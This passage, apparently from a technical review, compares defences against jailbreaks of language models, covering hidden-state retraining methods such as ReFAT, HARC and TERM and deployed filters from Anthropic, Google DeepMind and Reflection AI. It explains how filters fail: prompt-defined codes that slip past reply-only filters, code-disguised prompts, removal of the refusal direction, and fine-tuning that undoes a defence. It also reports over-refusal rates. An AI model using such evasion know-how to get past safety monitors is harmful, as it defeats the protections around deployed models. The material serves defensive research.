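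Before this training, five of six attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded between 43.9% and 96.0% of the time, and the sixth hardly ever did. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 2.9% of the time. The model also refused fewer harmless but alarming-sounding requests (14.4%, down from 17.1%). The researchers also tested DeepAlign against an attack adapted to target the layers they had retrained. It succeeded on 2% to 7% of 100 requests in Llama-3-8B. This is stronger evidence than standard attacks provide, although the same team designed both the defence and the attack.

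They also retested circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B, where the original version of the adapted attack succeeded 81.0% of the time. The circuit-breaker model refused 53.7% of the harmless requests that sound alarming, compared with 11.9% for the original model. Chua and colleagues found almost no increase in refusals on XSTest, but that result may be too favourable because Zou and colleagues had included XSTest among their harmless training examples.

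### Refusing without the usual signal

Training can also make a model depend less on a single direction. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) remove the refusal direction from the hidden states of harmful requests during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. In the earlier example with the direction (0.8, 0.6), the state (3, 1) had a reading of 3.0. Subtracting 3.0 times the direction leaves (0.6, −0.8), whose reading is zero. The model must use other evidence of harm that remains in the state. The method, called ReFAT, recomputes the direction every four training steps because the hidden states keep changing.

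Yu and colleagues tested this training on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. In Mistral, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 73.8% to 18.9%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered also fell, from 92.4% to 88.4%. One of the attacks removed the refusal direction during use, as the training had, and its success rate in Gemma fell from 92.8% to 18.8%. This tests an attacker who knows which direction the training removed, but not one who looks for a different direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that affect refusal. Some optimised prompts still worked when they led the model to answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied language.

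HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues built on their two readings, links harm to refusal instead. For a harmful request, it lowers

$$\max(0,\, m - a) + \max(0,\, m - r)$$

where *a* is the cosine between the state at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, *r* is the cosine between the state at the last template token and the refusal direction, and *m* is a target. If *m* were 0.5, a jailbreak with *a* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1 would have a loss of 0.4, all from the low refusal reading. For harmless requests, the loss pushes both readings down to zero. Similar losses apply to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its harmless answers close to the original model's.

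In Qwen-2.5-7B, HARC reduced the average success rate over four attacks from 63.2% to 13.3%. It also reduced the share of XSTest requests that the model refused from 9.1% to 2.6%. Prompts from DAN and PAIR moved close to ordinary harmful requests on the two readings. CodeAttack prompts stayed near harmless requests, and the attack's success rate fell only from 41.7% to 34.0%.

Chua and colleagues think the loss had little effect on CodeAttack's states because they were nearly perpendicular to both directions. That doesn't fit the formula, since a small turn changes a cosine most when two directions are perpendicular. A simpler explanation is that the training requests came from a general collection and may have included few disguised as code. The 32-token window may also matter, since in an example from Zhang and colleagues, a CodeAttack reply reached its harmful content only after about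 187 tokens.

The HARC paper did not test attackers who knew about the method, but it did show that someone with access to the weights could undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples. Coupling the harmfulness and refusal readings may also make filters less useful. If the two rise and fall together, a filter that uses the harmfulness reading may mostly catch requests the model already refuses.

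### Adjusting hidden states during the reply

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, leave the weights alone and change one layer's output while the model writes. TERM monitors how widely the layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens and compares this with its spread at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more spread out than before, a control signal *C* rises, and TERM scales down what the layer adds to the state:

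$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega = \max(-1,\, 1 - \beta C)$$

Suppose one number enters the layer as 3 and leaves as 5, so the layer adds 2. An ω of 0.5 halves that contribution, so the number leaves as 4, and an ω of −1 reverses it, so the number leaves as 1. The constant β sets how strongly the method reacts.

TERM cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 58.6% to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 69.7% to 10.7% in Gemma-2-9B. Both models also refused fewer harmless requests. The results were much weaker in some other models. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%, and in Qwen3-14B, refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Dang and colleagues leave testing TERM against attackers who adapt to it for future work.

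TERM depends on reversing the layer's contribution. When ω could not go below zero, and so could not reverse the contribution, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 58.3% of the time, only slightly below the 61.9% without any defence. TERM does not use a harmfulness or refusal direction, but the researchers later found that harmful states had moved towards the refusal direction.

### What a lower success rate proves

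All six methods that act on hidden states have results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table averages results across the attacks in each study. Three studies also tested ordinary refusal training on the same data.

| Method | Attack success before | After ordinary refusal training | After the method | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 40.9% | – | 4.1% | 2.2%, 6.2% |
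| Latent adversarial training | 21.8% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.0%, 0.2% |
| DeepAlign | 65.3% | – | 2.4% | 11.9%, 10.1% |
| ReFAT | 23.9% | 23.4% | 8.3% | 2.8%, 2.4% |
| HARC | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 10.9%, 3.5% |
| TERM | 61.9% | – | 3.0% | 5.6%, 1.4% |

The attacks, requests and graders differ between studies, so the rows don't show which method is best. Comparing each method with ordinary training in the same row is more informative. Ordinary training, which applied no loss to hidden states, achieved about four-fifths of HARC's reduction in attack success. HARC had a clearer advantage on XSTest, where it refused 3.5% of requests, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. Part of that advantage may come from HARC's loss term for preserving harmless answers, which ordinary training lacked.

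ReFAT has the best control, because its comparison model differed only in keeping the refusal direction during training. In Llama, ordinary training hardly helped, so removing the direction accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In Mistral and Gemma, it accounts for about half.

These results are good evidence that changing hidden states can make a model more robust. They don't show that overlap between harmful and harmless states caused the original failures, because retraining also changes other things, such as how readily the model refuses and how it continues a harmful opening. CodeAttack stayed camouflaged after HARC and remained the hardest attack to stop, which is consistent with overlap being the cause. But DPO, which has no loss on hidden states, cut CodeAttack's success rate in Llama from 35.0% to 15.7%, while HARC cut it only to 29.0%.

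Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing the link between separation and resistance to attack by training several variants of DeepAlign. Removing either part of the main loss made harmful and harmless replies harder to separate and raised the success rate of all three attacks they tried. But each variant also changed what the model learned to write. Removing the loss that preserves harmless conversations reduced attack success to 0%, but only because the model produced nonsense. Zhang and colleagues also measured separation on replies from the original model, because the retrained one gave too few harmful answers.

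An experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that many jailbreaks succeed without camouflage in the reply. They left the model unchanged and ran a small nonlinear probe on every token it wrote, stopping the reply if the probe flagged one. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced the jailbreaks' average success rate from 32.6% to 6.8%. Circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1% at the same rate of refusing harmless requests. The probe could therefore recognise most of the harmful replies without any retraining of the model, at least when the attacker didn't know about the probe. The prompts might still have looked safe when the model began to answer.

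Yu and colleagues tested the prompts without retraining the models. They took successful jailbreaks and reset the reading along the refusal direction to its average for plainly worded harmful requests. Attack success dropped sharply in all three models, so these jailbreaks depended on lowering that reading. But raising it can make a model refuse harmless requests too, as Arditi and colleagues found with the question about yoga. The experiment therefore shows that the jailbreaks had to suppress refusal, but not that they had to make the request look harmless.

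## Filters in deployed systems

Retraining makes jailbreaks less likely to work but doesn't stop all of them, so companies also put filters around their commercial models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have each published measurements of filters they built, nearly all from their own tests.

### Separate filters for prompts and replies

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025, uses one language model to check the prompt and another to check the reply. The name refers to a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, for example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes training examples for each item, and Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and jailbreak versions. To cover a new kind of harm, the company can change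 the list and generate new examples.

After every token, the reply filter produces a score estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an automated test using jailbreaks kept out of the training data. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model without filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for real requests by 0.38 percentage points.

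Anthropic had invited 405 participants to attack an earlier prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. It offered up to $15,000 for one. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions, so this result and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems. Anthropic reports that someone in a bounty programme did find one universal jailbreak.

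One report in the prototype test looked like a full success but depended on a software fault. The filter detected the harm and flagged the reply, but the system around it was too slow to stop the text, so participants could receive up to 128 more tokens.

### Why a reply needs its prompt

Further testing exposed attacks that worked because each filter checked only half of the conversation. Suppose a filter must stop a chatbot from revealing the murderer in a detective novel. A user gives each suspect a colour, with green for the doctor, and asks what colour to paint a shelf to match the murderer. The chatbot replies, "I would paint it green." This looks like decorating advice unless it is read with the prompt, which shows that green means the doctor.

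Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then the reply, in batches of tokens. The impossibility result for coded replies doesn't apply to this classifier because it still has the prompt when it checks the reply. Testers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight forbidden questions past the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours, and one that did so past the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The two systems protected different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this had little effect on the results.

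Disguising a conversation can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive a wrong answer. The difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less. Neither attack used a code defined only in the prompt, so these figures don't show how much that kind of disguise reduces accuracy.

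### A probe in front of a larger filter

The exchange classifier used a lot of compute because a fairly large model had to process every conversation. In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more. The first filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

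In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model screened all traffic and sent about 10% to a larger model that used three times as much compute. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the cascade averages 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for using the large model every time. The small model accounts for 77% of the 1.3 units, so replacing it offered the largest further reduction.

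A linear probe was the obvious replacement. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, had already reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. They estimate that, for a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token.

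The labels for training the probe apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation may begin with ordinary questions that the probe shouldn't learn to flag. Cunningham and colleagues address this by giving each token a weight in the training loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Here *z_t* is the probe's score at token *t*, averaged over the latest 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. If a conversation had only three scores, −2, 0 and 3, their weights would be less than 1%, about 5% and about 95%. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, most of the weight falls on the highest score, the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

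In the final system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The decision then depends on both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the probe's score is 2. If the classifier's score is −1, the total is 0.65 and the system refuses. If the classifier's score is −3, the total is −0.25 and the conversation continues.

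The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to separate filters | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
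| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large, though part of it comes from newer models and better software. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. If its vulnerability rate were the same as that of the cascade of two language models, testers would expect to find 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about half the time by chance.

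Anthropic says that the refusal rate fell by 87%, based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38-point increase reported in 2025. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the filter running in the background. It is only about a third lower than the rate for the separate filters in the table, and slightly higher than the rates for the two systems in between.

### How long the filters withstand attack

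Nobody found a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme had found some against the cascade of two language models, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

Automated attacks have since become much stronger. In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared an automated attacker with the best human submissions against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. On eight questions per generation, the automated attacker won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one to two days, while the human bounties had run for weeks or months. Hours of human testing are therefore a poor guide to how long a filter would withstand an automated attack. The comparison only ranks the attacks, so it doesn't give a success rate for either. Anthropic also says in the roadmap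 that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, evaluated several versions of the classifiers before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. However, the figures in the table all come from Anthropic.

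Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text filters because attackers can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. But Bailey and colleagues produced harmful behaviour with inconspicuous hidden states, and Karne lowered the harmfulness reading just by making requests milder. The low number of vulnerabilities is better evidence for Anthropic's system than the general argument about probes.

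### Harm hidden in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read one layer near the middle of the model and examine only the prompt. Google DeepMind drew on this work when it added probes to public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was the length of prompts, which can reach about a million tokens. Suppose a probe gives harmful tokens a score of 8 and ordinary ones −1, and a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains a harmful request of ten tokens. The average score is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead would catch the request, but it would also flag a harmless prompt that contained a single odd token with a score of 8.

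The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within each run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. In the example, the harmful request gets 8, while the run with one odd token and nine ordinary ones gets (8 − 9) / 10 = −0.1. The real probe also learns how much weight to give each token.

They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on long ones:

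| Filter | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the prompt and instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% |

When its training data also included long prompts, the attention probe missed only 1.3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. The failure therefore came from the training examples, not from missing information in the hidden states. But training with long prompts cost 22 times as much as training without them.

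The selected probe had an overall error of 2.64%, close to the 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so it can be low even when miss rates are high. The probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 20.7%. The probe missed fewer jailbreaks from public sources than Flash did, 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

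Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to Flash, a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either filter alone. A cascade could also have a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlapped, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

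A cascade can't correct a confident mistake by its first filter. If the probe scores a harmful prompt well below the lower threshold, the cascade never passes it to the language model. Camouflage against the probe therefore gets past the whole cascade, even if the language model would have flagged the request. Anthropic's system has the same weakness at any given moment, but its probe keeps scoring the exchange during the reply and can still flag it later.

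Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", meaning attacks that adjust to the filter. They cite other researchers who argue that preventing such attacks may be impossible. The paper's results support using probes to catch many harmful requests with little computation, but not relying on them to stop someone who can keep testing them.

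### Scoring every token in long sessions

Reflection AI's Iris Cyber Probe, published in November 2026, scores every token on both sides of a session. Alfano and colleagues divided their training sessions into passages and labelled each one separately, so the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then stop flagging if the model refused. Probes trained with one label per session were better at detecting that a session contained harm, but much worse at locating it.

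The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the Kimi K3 text filter. It also flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%), so part of its higher recall came from flagging more text overall. The probe still did better across thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless passages, scoring 0.884 compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3, on a scale where chance is 0.5.

These figures depend on labels from a language model that followed Reflection AI's policy. In sessions with some harmful content, the probe flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless. The researchers read some of these flagged passages and found that many seemed harmful, so the probe may be more accurate than the figures suggest. The probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from a separate public collection.

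With 64 users at once, the probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6% with an extra graphics processor and by 4.8% without one. The probe adds negligible computation, but the system must wait for each score before it releases a token.

Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded jailbreaks from an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded against Beam. The probe flagged 1,171 of these before the answer began and another 24 during it, but missed the remaining 87 (0.56% of all attempts).

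The probe could detect 91% of the successful attacks from the model's hidden states before the model began its answer, so those attacks were not camouflaged from this probe. But the replay didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe, and some of the probe's training data came from Gray Swan, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise.

### One layer or several

Only Cunningham and colleagues directly compared probes that use different numbers of layers. Their probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks, and every version with fewer layers did worse. This fits Sim and Park's finding that combining layers gives a modest improvement. Because the test used recorded attacks, it doesn't show whether a probe on several layers is harder to evade on purpose.

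The other two companies' results don't settle the question. Kramár and colleagues used one layer and list the lack of an all-layer test as a limitation. Alfano and colleagues designed a probe that can read several layers, but the version they report reads only layer 26. They chose that layer after trying three separately, and didn't test the three together.

### When a second filter helps

Anthropic's results on combining filters seem to conflict with Karne's. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a small external classifier let through fewer attacks together than either did alone. The scores of these two filters were also less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Karne found almost no benefit from combining filters when the total false-positive rate had to stay the same. The two studies tested very different combinations:

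| | Cunningham and colleagues | Karne |
|---|---|---|
| What the filters read | Prompt and reply | Prompt only |
| Kind of harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Many kinds, including fraud and harassment |
| Where the filters came from | One company, which trained them on the same kind of data | Several developers, plus probes trained on a public dataset |
| Harmful test items | About 7,000 exchanges by people trying to break the filters | 344 requests that the model answered only in milder wording |
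| Share of ordinary prompts flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| How the filters were combined | Average of the scores | Flag if either filter does, or average the scores |

Both studies set their thresholds on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic's limit was stricter, so a looser limit can't explain its better result. But a filter for a few kinds of weapons may meet a strict limit more easily, because few ordinary prompts resemble what it is meant to detect.

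How a system combines filters also matters. In the earlier example with bell-curve scores, a filter that flags 1% of harmless prompts has a threshold of 2.33 and misses a harmful request that scores 1.8. If a system flags a prompt when either of two such filters does, and their scores are unrelated, each threshold must rise to about 2.57 to keep flagging only 1% of harmless prompts. A harmful request that scores 1.8 on both filters still gets through.

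If the system averages the scores instead, the threshold becomes

$$2.33\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' scores for harmless prompts. If the scores are unrelated, the threshold falls to 1.65 and the system catches the request. If ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 2.02 and the system misses it. Averaging therefore works best when the filters agree about harmful requests but make different mistakes on harmless ones.

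Averaging beat the best single filter for only one of Karne's 21 pairs, so it isn't a complete explanation. The quality of the filters probably matters too, because averaging a good filter with a much weaker one can give worse results than using the good one alone. Anthropic's probe was almost as good as the small classifier it was paired with. In Karne's test, the probes caught about a fifth of the indirect requests that the model answered, while the best text filter caught more than half.

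Reading the reply may also have helped Anthropic, since a mild request can lead to an openly harmful answer. But it isn't always necessary. Kramár and colleagues' cascade read only prompts and still had a lower measured error than its parts, though the difference was uncertain.

The two findings about shared mistakes are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues showed that a probe and a classifier were less alike than two classifiers, but the probe and classifier could still share mistakes. They chose the averaging weights using the test data, which favours the combination, although equal weights did nearly as well. Their result is good evidence for combining a strong probe with a strong classifier when both are trained for the same narrow task. A company that adds a general-purpose probe to a general-purpose text filter has more reason to expect Karne's result.
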